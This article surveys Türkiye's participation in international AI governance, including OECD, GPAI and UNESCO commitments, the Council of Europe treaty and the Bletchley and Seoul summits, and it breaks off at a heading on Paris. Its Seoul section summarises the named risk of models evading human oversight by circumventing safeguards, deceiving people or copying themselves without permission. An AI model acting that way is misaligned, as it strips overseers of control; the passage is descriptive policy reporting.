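# Türkiye in international AI governance forums and AI safety summits

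## Who speaks for Türkiye on AI abroad

Since 2019, the job of representing Türkiye in international efforts to govern artificial intelligence (AI) has passed from an office under the Turkish president to two ministries. The country's participation began that year, when it adhered to the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It has since joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts, and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. In September 2026 it signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

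Such texts differ greatly in what a government is expected to do, but news reports tend to say "signed" for all of them.

### Four kinds of commitment

Only a treaty binds a state in law. A government that signs one signals that it intends to join, and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Once it ratifies, it must carry out the terms in good faith and cannot use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so. Article 90 of Türkiye's constitution requires parliament to approve most ratifications by statute. The treaty then has the force of law, and where it concerns fundamental rights it overrides conflicting statutes. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened a treaty on AI, its framework convention, for signature in 2024. Türkiye helped negotiate it, but that does not oblige it to join.

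The OECD regards adherence to a recommendation as a political commitment and expects governments to do their best to put it into practice. OECD staff follow up with surveys and reviews, but a government that does nothing faces no legal action or penalty. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, is stricter about procedure. Its constitution requires each member state to bring a newly adopted recommendation before its competent authorities, normally within a year, and later report on what it has done, but the state does not have to change its laws.

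Membership of a body, by contrast, concerns participation more than policy. A member gets a seat and a say. In return, it follows the body's rules, pays any dues, and supplies people for the work. A government that joins but sends nobody to the working groups mainly loses influence.

Summits usually produce a political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration or the 2026 call. Governments agree on a wording and publish it with a list of the countries that support it. Parliament has no vote, and often nobody checks afterwards whether governments follow the declaration. A government that ignores it risks embarrassment and the loss of some goodwill, which may or may not be enough to matter.

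Who may commit a country also depends on whether the commitment is binding. A head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can bind a state to a treaty without the written authority that anyone else normally needs. A minister, an ambassador or the head of an agency can make non-binding commitments. Since no treaty requires a country to follow up on these, much depends on whether an office at home has the staff and mandate to do so. In Türkiye, the Digital Transformation Office (DTO) was that office for several years.

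### The Digital Transformation Office

The DTO dates from 2018, when Türkiye moved from parliamentary to presidential government. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan set up four offices that reported directly to him, for digital transformation, finance, human resources and investment, through Presidential Decree No. 1, published in the Official Gazette on 10 July 2018. Dilaveroğlu (2025), in *183 Nolu Cumhurbaşkanlığı Kararnamesi Kapsamında Cumhurbaşkanlığı Ofislerine Yönelik Gerçekleşen Değişiklikler*, a study of how a later decree changed these offices, compares them to the Executive Office of the US president, since both provide specialist staff who help a president oversee the ministries and develop policy. Each Turkish office had its own budget and legal personality. The constitution allows a president to create such a body by decree, without a vote in parliament.

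Representing Türkiye abroad is not among the thirteen duties that the Turkish court of accounts, Sayıştay (2025), listed in its audit of the DTO for 2024. The office's duties included leading the digital transformation of the public sector, helping deliver e-government services, developing strategies for the use of big data in government, and leading and coordinating AI applications in priority public projects. Two duties come closest to a legal basis for representing the country. One is the last on the list, to do whatever else the president assigned. The other is a general task that Dilaveroğlu attributes to all four offices, to cooperate with national and international bodies on producing and sharing information.

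AI diplomacy can only have been a small part of the DTO's work. According to the audit, the office employed 121 people, including 41 specialists and 26 analysts. It had about 750 million lira available in 2024, of which 200 million was earmarked for running the national e-government portal and 180 million for e-government projects in Northern Cyprus.

### The National AI Strategy 2021–2025

The DTO's best-known work on AI was the country's first national AI strategy, which it wrote with the Ministry of Industry and Technology. Erdoğan put the strategy into effect by presidential circular in August 2021. International cooperation was one of its six priorities. *Türkiye's AI diplomacy* (2023), an article from TRT World, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, summarises the aims of that priority as participation in global data governance, work on responsible AI, and joint projects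 with "strategically important countries" and leading technology organisations. As summarised, these aims are loose, because a government could claim to have met the first two by sending people to meetings, and the third depends on which countries count as strategic.

The government's own accounts differ on how much of the strategy it carried out. In GovInsider's interview *As use matures, Türkiye moves to the next stage*, apparently from late 2024, the DTO's head Yusuf Tancan said that 34 of the 122 original projects were complete and another 40 were on track. The government had dropped 22 because it expected little from them. A little over a quarter of the projects were therefore finished with about a year to go. *Türkiye Yapay Zeka Eylem Planı'na ilişkin Cumhurbaşkanı Genelgesi Resmi Gazete'de* (Duyar, 2026) reports that Erdoğan's August 2026 circular on the next plan nevertheless describes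 the strategy as implemented, with important gains. That could still be right if most of the remaining projects finished in 2025, but the DTO closed that year.

The Ministry of Industry and Technology and the DTO wrote the strategy and ran it together, reviewing progress every quarter. By 2024 the ministry had the larger share of the work, judging by an interim action plan that the government adopted that July. The plan is available in English as *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. It lists a responsible institution and supporting institutions for each action. Among the first 44 actions, which cover training, research, data and regulation, the ministry leads or co-leads ten and the DTO six. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads none and supports two, one on attracting foreign AI talent and the other on persuading global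 technology companies to do their research in Türkiye.

Two of the DTO's six actions relate to commitments made abroad. One, shared with the industry and trade ministries, was to bring Turkish rules on the development, use and sale of AI into line with international norms. The other, which the DTO led alone, was to create a framework for assessing AI systems against a set of values and principles. Tancan told GovInsider that "foundational work" to align Turkish AI policy with the European Union's AI Act was already under way. Türkiye is not an EU member and had no duty to do this.

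### Turkish delegates in the AI forums

The TRT World article, published in May 2023, gives the fullest account of the DTO's work abroad. It describes officials from the DTO, the industry ministry and the foreign ministry as representing Türkiye side by side in international bodies "such as the EU, G7 and OECD". Türkiye belongs to the OECD but not to the EU or G7, so its officials could take part in those two only as guests or partners.

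TRT World reports that Türkiye took part in the OECD's network of AI experts and its Working Party on AI Governance, the committee where governments discuss AI policy. The article does not name a delegate to either.

GPAI approved Türkiye's application in November 2022. The foreign ministry announced that Türkiye had joined and promised active participation. The DTO then provided the country's high-level representation and technical specialists. Zümrüt Müftüoğlu, who holds a doctorate in privacy-enhancing AI technologies, represented Türkiye in some of the working groups, where one of her projects concerned ways to share data without exposing the people it describes. In international organisations, it is common for diplomats to handle accession and a specialist agency to do the work that follows.

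The third forum was the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted the framework convention. The stakes were higher there than at the OECD or GPAI because the committee was writing a treaty. Şeyma Özcan of the DTO wrote, in a book from the Ankara think tank SETA, that the Turkish delegation was actively trying to shape and finalise the text. But Özcan was writing from inside the government and cited no Turkish proposal that would let readers judge the claim.

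The DTO had an international relations department, under Safa Uslu, so its presence abroad was more than occasional. There is little else on the public record. TRT World names three international bodies but links none of them to a dated meeting, and it doesn't mention the G20 or UNESCO. It is hard to establish even which institution represented Türkiye at those two when AI was on the agenda.

### The closure of the office in 2025

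Erdoğan abolished the DTO by Presidential Decree No. 183, published in the Official Gazette on 28 March 2025 (issue 32855). He closed the finance and human resources offices by the same decree, and the posts of their heads and deputy heads ended immediately. Dilaveroğlu, who compared the decree with the earlier rules article by article, sees it as simplifying the presidency by merging similar functions. Sayıştay confirms the closure and cites the same Gazette issue, but misprints the year as 2024. The DTO was still operating in late 2024, when Tancan spoke of a new four-year AI strategy that it planned to publish.

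Most of the DTO's work went to the Cybersecurity Directorate, which Erdoğan had founded on 8 January 2025. According to Dilaveroğlu, the directorate took over leading the public sector's digital transformation, leading the use of AI in public bodies, and providing e-government services. One minor duty, coordinating the electronic register of state bodies and their units at home and abroad, went to the personnel department in the president's secretariat, whose list of duties now describes it in the same words.

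The new directorate is primarily a security agency. According to the Directorate of Communications' *Türkiye establishes cybersecurity directorate to combat cyber threats*, it carries out the decisions of a Cybersecurity Board chaired by Erdoğan, which includes the ministries of the interior, justice, defence, transport and industry. It also has departments for public-sector AI and the digital state, but the lawyers Yazıcıoğlu, Işık and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the directorate was not yet fully operational and had issued no regulations.

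All three tasks concern the Turkish state's own use of technology, not national AI policy or cooperation with other countries. The directorate took over the e-government portal, but not obviously the DTO's seats at the OECD and GPAI, and it is unclear who held those seats in the months after March 2025.

### The two ministries today

On 24 December 2025, nine months after the closure, Erdoğan signed Decree No. 191, which gave the Ministry of Industry and Technology a written mandate for AI cooperation abroad. It took effect the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Decree No. 191 amending Certain Presidential Decrees*, the decree renamed one of the ministry's departments the General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence and widened its duties. The directorate now draws up and carries out AI policy and strategy, supports research, sets standards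 for data centres and develops international cooperation. The DTO's list of duties never included international cooperation, so the ministry's position is stronger on paper.

Sadullah Uzun headed the directorate in July 2026. The ministry also coordinates the current national Action Plan 2026–2030. Under the plan, Türkiye is to send technical opinions or position papers to the OECD, the G20, the United Nations and UNESCO and to sign cooperation agreements with at least five countries by the end of 2027, according to the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Yapay zeka için "diplomasi trafiği" artacak, vitrin İstanbul olacak*.

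The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has no comparable AI mandate in Decree No. 191. Its role comes from its general responsibility for foreign relations, and it acts at the political level. It announced Türkiye's entry into GPAI in 2022, and in October 2026 Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan spoke for the country at the first meeting under the Norwegian and Finnish call, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Dışişleri Bakanı Fidan "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı*.

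In practice, the foreign ministry handles meetings of leaders, and the industry ministry supplies the policy and the technical work. Their roles overlap, since the industry minister also makes the kind of diplomatic statement a foreign minister would make. DHA's *Bakan Kacır* reports that in November 2026 the industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, told the TRT World Forum, a conference run by the state broadcaster, that Türkiye was determined to help shape a global AI framework founded on human responsibility, safety and the meaningful participation of all nations.

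Responsibilities overlap at home as well. In July 2026 Uzun said his directorate would design an AI section for the e-government portal, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye'nin Yapay Zeka Eylem Planı KÜME Vakfı'ndaki söyleşi etkinliğinde ele alındı*. The 2025 decree, however, assigns e-government services to the Cybersecurity Directorate. The government's answer to such problems is a National AI Board, which is to set priorities, steer investment and coordinate the institutions. The board was still a plan in late August 2026, when TRT Haber's *"Ulusal Yapay Zeka Kurulu" oluşturuluyor* announced it.

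## The OECD AI Principles, GPAI and the UNESCO Recommendation

Between 2019 and 2022, Türkiye accepted the OECD AI Principles, joined in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and became a member of GPAI. None of these is legally binding. Türkiye also helped write a legally binding treaty on AI but had not signed it as of late October 2026.

### The OECD AI Principles

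OECD ministers adopted the AI Principles, formally a Recommendation on AI, in Paris in May 2019. The OECD adopts such texts by consensus, so Türkiye, a founding member, adhered by agreeing with the other members, without the involvement of the Turkish parliament.

The OECD text contains five principles for those who develop or run AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its results. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and those who develop or run them should be accountable for how they work. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in research, support the data and computing that AI depends on, adopt policies that help AI move from research into use, prepare workers,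 and cooperate internationally. Almost any government with an AI strategy already follows some of these recommendations, so it can easily claim compliance. The principles are more demanding, especially the one on human rights.

OECD countries revised the text in May 2024, largely because generative and general-purpose AI had developed quickly. One addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. Yusuf Tancan, then acting head of the DTO, described the revision to a Turkish parliamentary commission on AI on 4 February 2025. According to the official transcript, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), he mentioned new attention to privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information. He said Türkiye had contributed actively and put forward its own priorities, but he named no Turkish proposal when describing the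 revision.

The OECD relies heavily on an online database, the Policy Navigator, to track what governments do with the principles. A contact point in each government can add entries, which OECD analysts may then update. By May 2023 the principles had 47 adherents and governments had reported more than 1,000 initiatives, according to a presentation from COMCEC (2025), the economic committee of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The database lists the initiatives governments have started but does not grade them.

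Türkiye's record on the OECD's country page is thin. In mid-November 2026, three months into the Action Plan 2026–2030, the page still opened with the expired 2021–2025 strategy. The entries below it included a three-year budget programme, a language-learning app and a tool that helps education ministry staff look up legislation. The entry closest to the OECD AI Principles was a 2025 guideline on AI ethics in education, which covers human rights, personal data and children's well-being.

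The Turkish contact point added the strategy to the OECD's database only on 9 July 2025, according to the OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025). By then the strategy was nearly four years old and the DTO had been closed for a few months. The late date may only mean that the OECD had reorganised its database, but the entry shows that some Turkish office was acting as contact point after the DTO closed.

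In February 2026 the OECD introduced a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index. The OECD (2026) says the index uses existing and new indicators to measure national AI capabilities and track progress on the Recommendation. The index should make it harder for a government to look active by listing projects, but because it includes capabilities, it will also give higher scores to countries with more computing power and talent.

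The principles have had little visible effect on Turkish law. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*, finds the values in the 2021–2025 strategy broadly consistent with international principles, but notes that the strategy does not formally adopt any framework. The European Union, which unlike the OECD controls access to a market, has been a stronger influence. Tancan told the commission that aligning with the EU's AI Act made commercial sense because the EU is Türkiye's main trading partner and Turkish firms will need certification to sell AI products there.

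### Membership of GPAI

GPAI was meant to help governments put the OECD's principles into practice by bringing officials together with researchers, companies and civil society. Its ministerial council approved Türkiye's application by consensus in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. The next day, in its *Press Release Regarding Türkiye's Membership to GPAI* (2022), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the country as a founding member of the OECD, a NATO ally and a G20 member with a fast-growing AI sector. The ministry expected Türkiye to gain help in adopting trustworthy AI, access to research across disciplines, and better coordination with other members. It also said that Türkiye would bring "added value" to the partnership, but didn't specify what.

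The founders had launched GPAI in June 2020, more than two years earlier. Tancan told parliament that Türkiye began the membership process in 2020 and completed it in 2022. Türkiye was not a founder because Canada and France had developed the idea within the G7, to which it does not belong, and the founding group consisted of the G7 and a limited number of other governments. This does not explain why joining took two years, since Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain all joined in December 2020. Neither Tancan nor the ministry gave a reason for the delay.

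After joining, Türkiye contributed to specific projects. Besides Zümrüt Müftüoğlu's project on privacy technologies, Tancan described a Turkish-led project on the public sector as a provider of data for AI. It examined how governments can share public data with private companies and what part the public sector should play in governing data. The DTO was doing related work at the time of the hearing, piloting a platform with the national statistics agency where authorised researchers could analyse data from different public bodies.

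It is harder to show that GPAI membership changed policy at home. Türkiye's national AI strategy was already fifteen months old when GPAI approved its membership, so membership can at most have influenced how the government carried out the strategy or its 2024 update. Caglayan Aksoy (2025), however, says in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* that Türkiye accelerated its efforts to develop a national AI strategy after the approval.

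In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work and kept its name. Its members are now all the OECD countries and the six GPAI members from outside the OECD. Norway and Switzerland, which had not joined GPAI, became members through the merger, while Türkiye had spent two years obtaining its membership. The main practical benefit for Türkiye is probably that its few specialists now have one set of meetings to cover instead of two. Türkiye would have become a member in 2024 even if it had never applied, so the value of its early membership depends on the work it did in the twenty months before the merger.

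The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023, deals with the safety and transparency of general-purpose AI and has a "Friends Group" for countries outside the G7. Tancan said that Türkiye was invited and took part through the industry ministry, so the ministry already had its own role in AI diplomacy while the DTO was still open.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, according to UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Türkiye joined the consensus, as it had with the OECD text, but the Recommendation goes further into policy. UNESCO says it sets out general values and principles as well as actions for states in areas such as gender, the environment, and communication and information.

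The UNESCO Recommendation's influence on Türkiye is easier to see than the OECD's. COMCEC's presentation lists eight AI principles from the Turkish strategy: proportionality, safety and security, fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, data sovereignty, and multi-stakeholder governance. Seven of the eight correspond to principles in the UNESCO text, in the same order. Türkiye published its strategy three months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so Türkiye probably worked from a draft.

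UNESCO has ten principles, and the Turkish list leaves out sustainability, awareness and literacy, and human oversight. The omission of human oversight matters most, since that principle keeps responsibility for AI decisions with people. The Turkish list also makes data sovereignty a separate principle, while UNESCO treats it as part of its principle on governance. *Yapay zekâ etiği ve kapsayıcılık* (Dinçer, 2026), a study of five policy documents from Turkish public institutions, likewise found a tendency to recast AI ethics in national terms. The documents endorsed diversity, equity and inclusion mostly symbolically, with few concrete means of achieving them.

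UNESCO gives states two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice: an ethical impact assessment and the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a self-study that a government carries out with UNESCO's help. UNESCO launched both in Prague in December 2022, at the request of member states. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* divides the self-study into five parts, covering law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Each part consists of indicators, some numerical and others descriptive. The self-study is meant to identify weaknesses in a country's institutions.

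Türkiye started its assessment on 12 March 2025. The DTO, the industry ministry and UNESCO held a launch event in Ankara, followed by workshops with public bodies, companies, academics and civil society organisations. The national human rights institution, TİHEK, sent an expert to a workshop on AI and data governance in the public sector, according to its *Participation was made in UNESCO RAM Türkiye Review Launch and Workshops* (2025). The DTO said the discussions would inform a report on Türkiye.

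Sixteen days later Erdoğan abolished the DTO. More than twenty months after the launch, there is still no sign of a published report. The industry ministry, a co-organiser, could have continued the assessment alone, but it is unclear whether it did. Other governments have finished theirs, including Bangladesh, whose report came out in November 2025.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law would require much more of Türkiye than any of these texts. Under the main duties listed by the Council of Europe, a state must ensure that people affected by an AI system can get enough information to challenge its decisions and can complain to a competent authority. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The state must also repeatedly assess the risks that AI systems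 pose to human rights and democracy, and be able to ban certain uses. A conference of the parties examines how far governments have complied.

Türkiye was closely involved in writing it. Tancan told parliament that the DTO had conducted all of Türkiye's negotiations. In February 2025 the office still headed the Turkish delegation to the Committee on Artificial Intelligence and held a place on the committee's bureau, the small group that steers its work. These roles are firmer evidence of influence than Şeyma Özcan's general statement that the delegation was trying to shape the text, but they do not show which provisions Türkiye wanted.

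At the start of the same hearing, Yunus Emre, an Istanbul MP, said that as far as he knew Türkiye had not signed. Tancan confirmed that the DTO was working with the foreign ministry to prepare for signature, and said Türkiye would sign soon.

Türkiye had not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by 23 October 2026, when the Dutch government's treaty register (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) showed 21 signatories. The Council of Europe's own list from June does not include Türkiye either. The EU signed for its members. Of the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had signed. The signatories include Türkiye's neighbours Armenia and Georgia, and every candidate for EU membership except Serbia and Türkiye.

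The government does not appear to have explained the delay. The DTO, the office that knew the treaty best, was closed seven weeks after Tancan's promise, but the foreign ministry was also preparing the signature and could have completed it. Article 90 of the constitution is a likelier obstacle than national security, because it would give the treaty domestic force and let people rely on it in Turkish courts. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions.

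So far Türkiye has lost little by waiting. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The only one to date is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May 2026. Still, the delay is somewhat inconsistent with what Turkish officials say abroad. In *Multi-Stakeholder Multilateralism for Human Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to a conference in Geneva, Türkiye's ambassador to the UN there, Burak Akçapar, said that ethics could not be "outsourced to voluntary pledges". However, the Turkish commitments he cited, to the UNESCO Recommendation, GPAI and a UN resolution on building AI capacity, are all voluntary.

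### Adherence and practice

In the same speech, Akçapar described the 2021 strategy as grounded in democratic values, human rights and the rule of law. Tancan told parliament that the government had completed 60 per cent of the strategy's first action plan, and pointed to new degree programmes, more computing power and guidance on personal data. He also cited ethical rules on AI for public officials, issued in 2024, and a circular on trustworthy AI in the public sector that he expected to become official soon.

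The 60 per cent figure seems high, because a few months earlier Tancan had told GovInsider that 34 of 122 projects, or 28 per cent, were complete. Adding the 40 he called on track brings the total to 61 per cent, so he may have been counting unfinished projects as finished.

The British consultancy Oxford Insights compares how ready governments are to use AI in its yearly *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026). The latest edition ranks Türkiye 48th of 195 countries, with 58.10 points out of 100, as Shiraliyeva (2026) reports in *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking*. Türkiye scores highest on public-sector adoption (77.59), policy capacity (77.00) and governance (68.18), and lowest on infrastructure (51.08), resilience (50.93), and the development and spread of AI (42.70). According to the assessment, national strategic commitments from several years ago "remain unfulfilled". Türkiye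 ranked 53rd of 188 the year before, but Oxford Insights has since changed the components of the index, so the rise may not mean much. A high score also doesn't show that a government complies with the OECD's principles, because it can be well prepared to use AI in ways that violate them.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, comes closer to testing compliance. It has rated countries every year since 2021. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covered 80 countries, and the 2026 edition sorts 90 into five tiers using 12 metrics, which CAIDP's director sets out in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026). Endorsing the OECD principles and implementing them are separate metrics, as are endorsing and implementing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Other metrics cover public participation,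 access to policy documents, algorithmic transparency, an independent AI agency, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe treaty.

Rotenberg's summary of the results does not place Türkiye in a tier, but some of the metrics are simple to apply. Türkiye has endorsed the OECD principles and the Universal Declaration, but not the treaty. It has no independent AI agency, and its work on the UNESCO Recommendation has not led to a published assessment. CAIDP campaigned for governments to sign the treaty, so it is not a neutral judge of it, and a country that stays out loses credit for that alone. The Turkish parliament's AI commission still heard from CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, who spoke by video link on 11 March 2025 about Türkiye's readiness and priorities, according to the TBMM transcript.

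The evidence is weakest on implementation. Türkiye has no comprehensive AI law, according to the legal guide Legal 500. The data protection authority has instead issued guidance, on generative AI in November 2025 and on workplace use and autonomous agents in February 2026. An AI bill was before parliament in March 2026, when the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford updated its survey of AI in justice systems. The survey also reports early-stage AI in Turkish law enforcement and the use of surveillance data to identify protesters. Surveillance data need not involve AI, but the principle on human rights and democratic values ought to make a difference in cases like this.

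In an 860-page draft report, parliament's commission has since called for a national AI authority and a law designed around Türkiye's own social, economic and security needs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*. The industry ministry drew on the commission's report for its new plan, according to the foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026). The engineers' and architects' union TMMOB (2026) objected that the commission had viewed AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency, and had not properly assessed the risks to workers, privacy, gender equality and public oversight. Several of those concerns also appear in the UNESCO Recommendation that Türkiye helped to adopt in 2021.

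## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Türkiye endorsed the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and one of the three texts from the second, in Seoul in 2024. It is not on the first list of supporters from Paris in 2025 or on the New Delhi list from 2026. Unlike the OECD or UNESCO, the summits have no members or permanent staff. Each host government invites the guests and leads the drafting of a political declaration, which the other governments decide whether to endorse.

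| Summit | Date | Text | Endorsers | Türkiye | Turkish representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | A deputy minister of industry and technology |
| Seoul (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and annex on safety science | 10 countries and the EU | Not on the list | None known |
| Seoul (ministers) | 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Unclear |
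| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 57 countries on the first list, plus organisations | Not on the first list | Unclear |
| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Not on the list | Unclear |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to discuss the safety of frontier AI. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days. LUMSA, a university in Rome, lists the EU and the 28 countries, which include Türkiye, the United States and China.

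The Declaration's best-known sentence warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Deliberate harm means misuse, such as a cyberattack. Unintentional harm includes loss of control, when a system doesn't act as its developers intended. The text singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds that frontier systems may make disinformation worse. Part of the problem, it says, is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

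By endorsing this, Türkiye accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The OECD AI Principles, which it adopted in 2019, had said only that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks.

The Declaration's commitments for governments are much weaker than its warning might suggest. Governments resolve to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, develop risk-based policies, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The text sets no deadlines and creates no body to check what governments do. Its firmest language gives companies that build frontier models a particular responsibility to make them safe, including through testing. None of the companies usually given as examples, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is Turkish. Türkiye could therefore endorse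 the text without changing a law or imposing costs on a Turkish firm.

A deputy minister from the Ministry of Industry and Technology represented Türkiye at the Bletchley summit, according to *Yapay Zeka Güvenliği Zirvesi’den Beklentiler* (2023), a briefing that the Istanbul think tank EDAM wrote that week. This was a fairly junior representative for a meeting where EDAM expected the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. EDAM does not name the deputy minister, and the delegation does not seem to have published any remarks.

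The industry ministry represented Türkiye at the Bletchley summit in late 2023, two years before it had a written mandate for such work. The Digital Transformation Office (DTO) still represented the country in other AI forums at the time.

EDAM's briefing also comes closest to a Turkish debate about the summit. EDAM explains that the organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control and left mass unemployment and disinformation to existing international bodies and national governments. Critics thought this neglected the harms AI was already causing. They also feared that technology companies would dominate the agenda and end up regulating themselves, as social media platforms had done in the early 2010s. EDAM took these objections seriously but considered bringing China, the EU, the United States and the large companies together a significant achievement. It thought the summits might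 come to resemble the UN climate conferences. That comparison was optimistic, because the climate conferences rest on a treaty that obliges governments to report their emissions, and the AI summits have no similar treaty.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the report. It summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might reduce them, but does not recommend policies. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit.

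Governments nominate the members of the report's advisory panel, who comment on the content, but the writers have the final say. The January 2025 edition lists Ahmet Halit Hatip of the Ministry of Industry and Technology as the panel member from Türkiye. The same ministry also supplied the country's delegate to Bletchley. Serving on the panel takes more work than endorsing a declaration, but the report doesn't record what individual members contributed.

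In Seoul, Türkiye and the other governments behind the Ministerial Statement resolved to support further reports of this kind.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three texts. On 21 May, leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety, and on 22 May, ministers adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Türkiye endorsed only the Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts with their lists of supporters.

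The hosts seem to have planned a small meeting of leaders followed by a larger one of ministers, so Türkiye's absence from the leaders' texts does not look like a refusal. The ten countries that endorsed those texts are the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Ministerial Statement, 17 are missing from the leaders' Declaration, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

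The Ministerial Statement is more precise than the Bletchley Declaration about what could go wrong, and describes two severe risks. A model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. A model could also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

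The ministers planned to identify thresholds for such risks, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took steps to reduce them. To set a threshold, governments and companies have to decide which capabilities matter, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and find a way to measure whether a model has them. A model above the threshold may still be safe enough to release if safeguards reduce the risk. The Statement therefore lists other factors to consider, including how well the safeguards withstand attack, how people are likely to use or misuse the model, and how many people it reaches.

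Accounts differ on how much Türkiye promised here. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release from the final day, presents the Statement as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The Statement itself is more cautious, saying that ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds.

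On paper, companies committed to more than governments did. The day before the ministers met, 16 AI companies, none of them Turkish, signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a framework explaining how they would measure their models' risks agreed to do so.

In the Ministerial Statement, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their own countries. This applies directly to Türkiye because people there use foreign models every day, even though no Turkish company builds frontier models. The Turkish government has done little so far to set up such a framework. The data protection authority's guidance on generative AI, for instance, covers personal data but not weapons or loss of control. The statement's passage on independent testing matters less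 to Türkiye for now because it covers only models developed in a signatory's own country.

It is unclear who represented Türkiye in Seoul. The Statement opens with "We, the Ministers of" and then lists countries, without naming any minister.

### The institutes' network

The leaders' annex led to the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Britain announced the first institute shortly before Bletchley. In the annex, the ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They suggested that members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, develop tests together and set up common technical resources.

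The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Türkiye was not among the founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Endorsing only the Ministerial Statement at Seoul did not exclude a country from the network. Kenya, like Türkiye, had endorsed only that statement, and it became a founding member six months later. But because Türkiye was outside the leaders' group, it missed the chance to help decide the network's purpose.

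The Ministerial Statement contains a looser promise. Governments plan to share good practice and test data, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". A country without a dedicated institute can therefore take part through a ministry or a research body. The ministers also agreed that testing should take account of different cultures and languages. This would be useful to Türkiye, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Turkish, and institutes elsewhere have little reason to check. But a country outside the network depends on the results that members choose to publish, and cannot easily ask them to test for its own concerns.

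It is not clear whether Türkiye has joined the network since 2024. Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan proposed opening it in 2026, which suggests that Türkiye was still outside it, although a member could also have proposed this.

### Paris, February 2025

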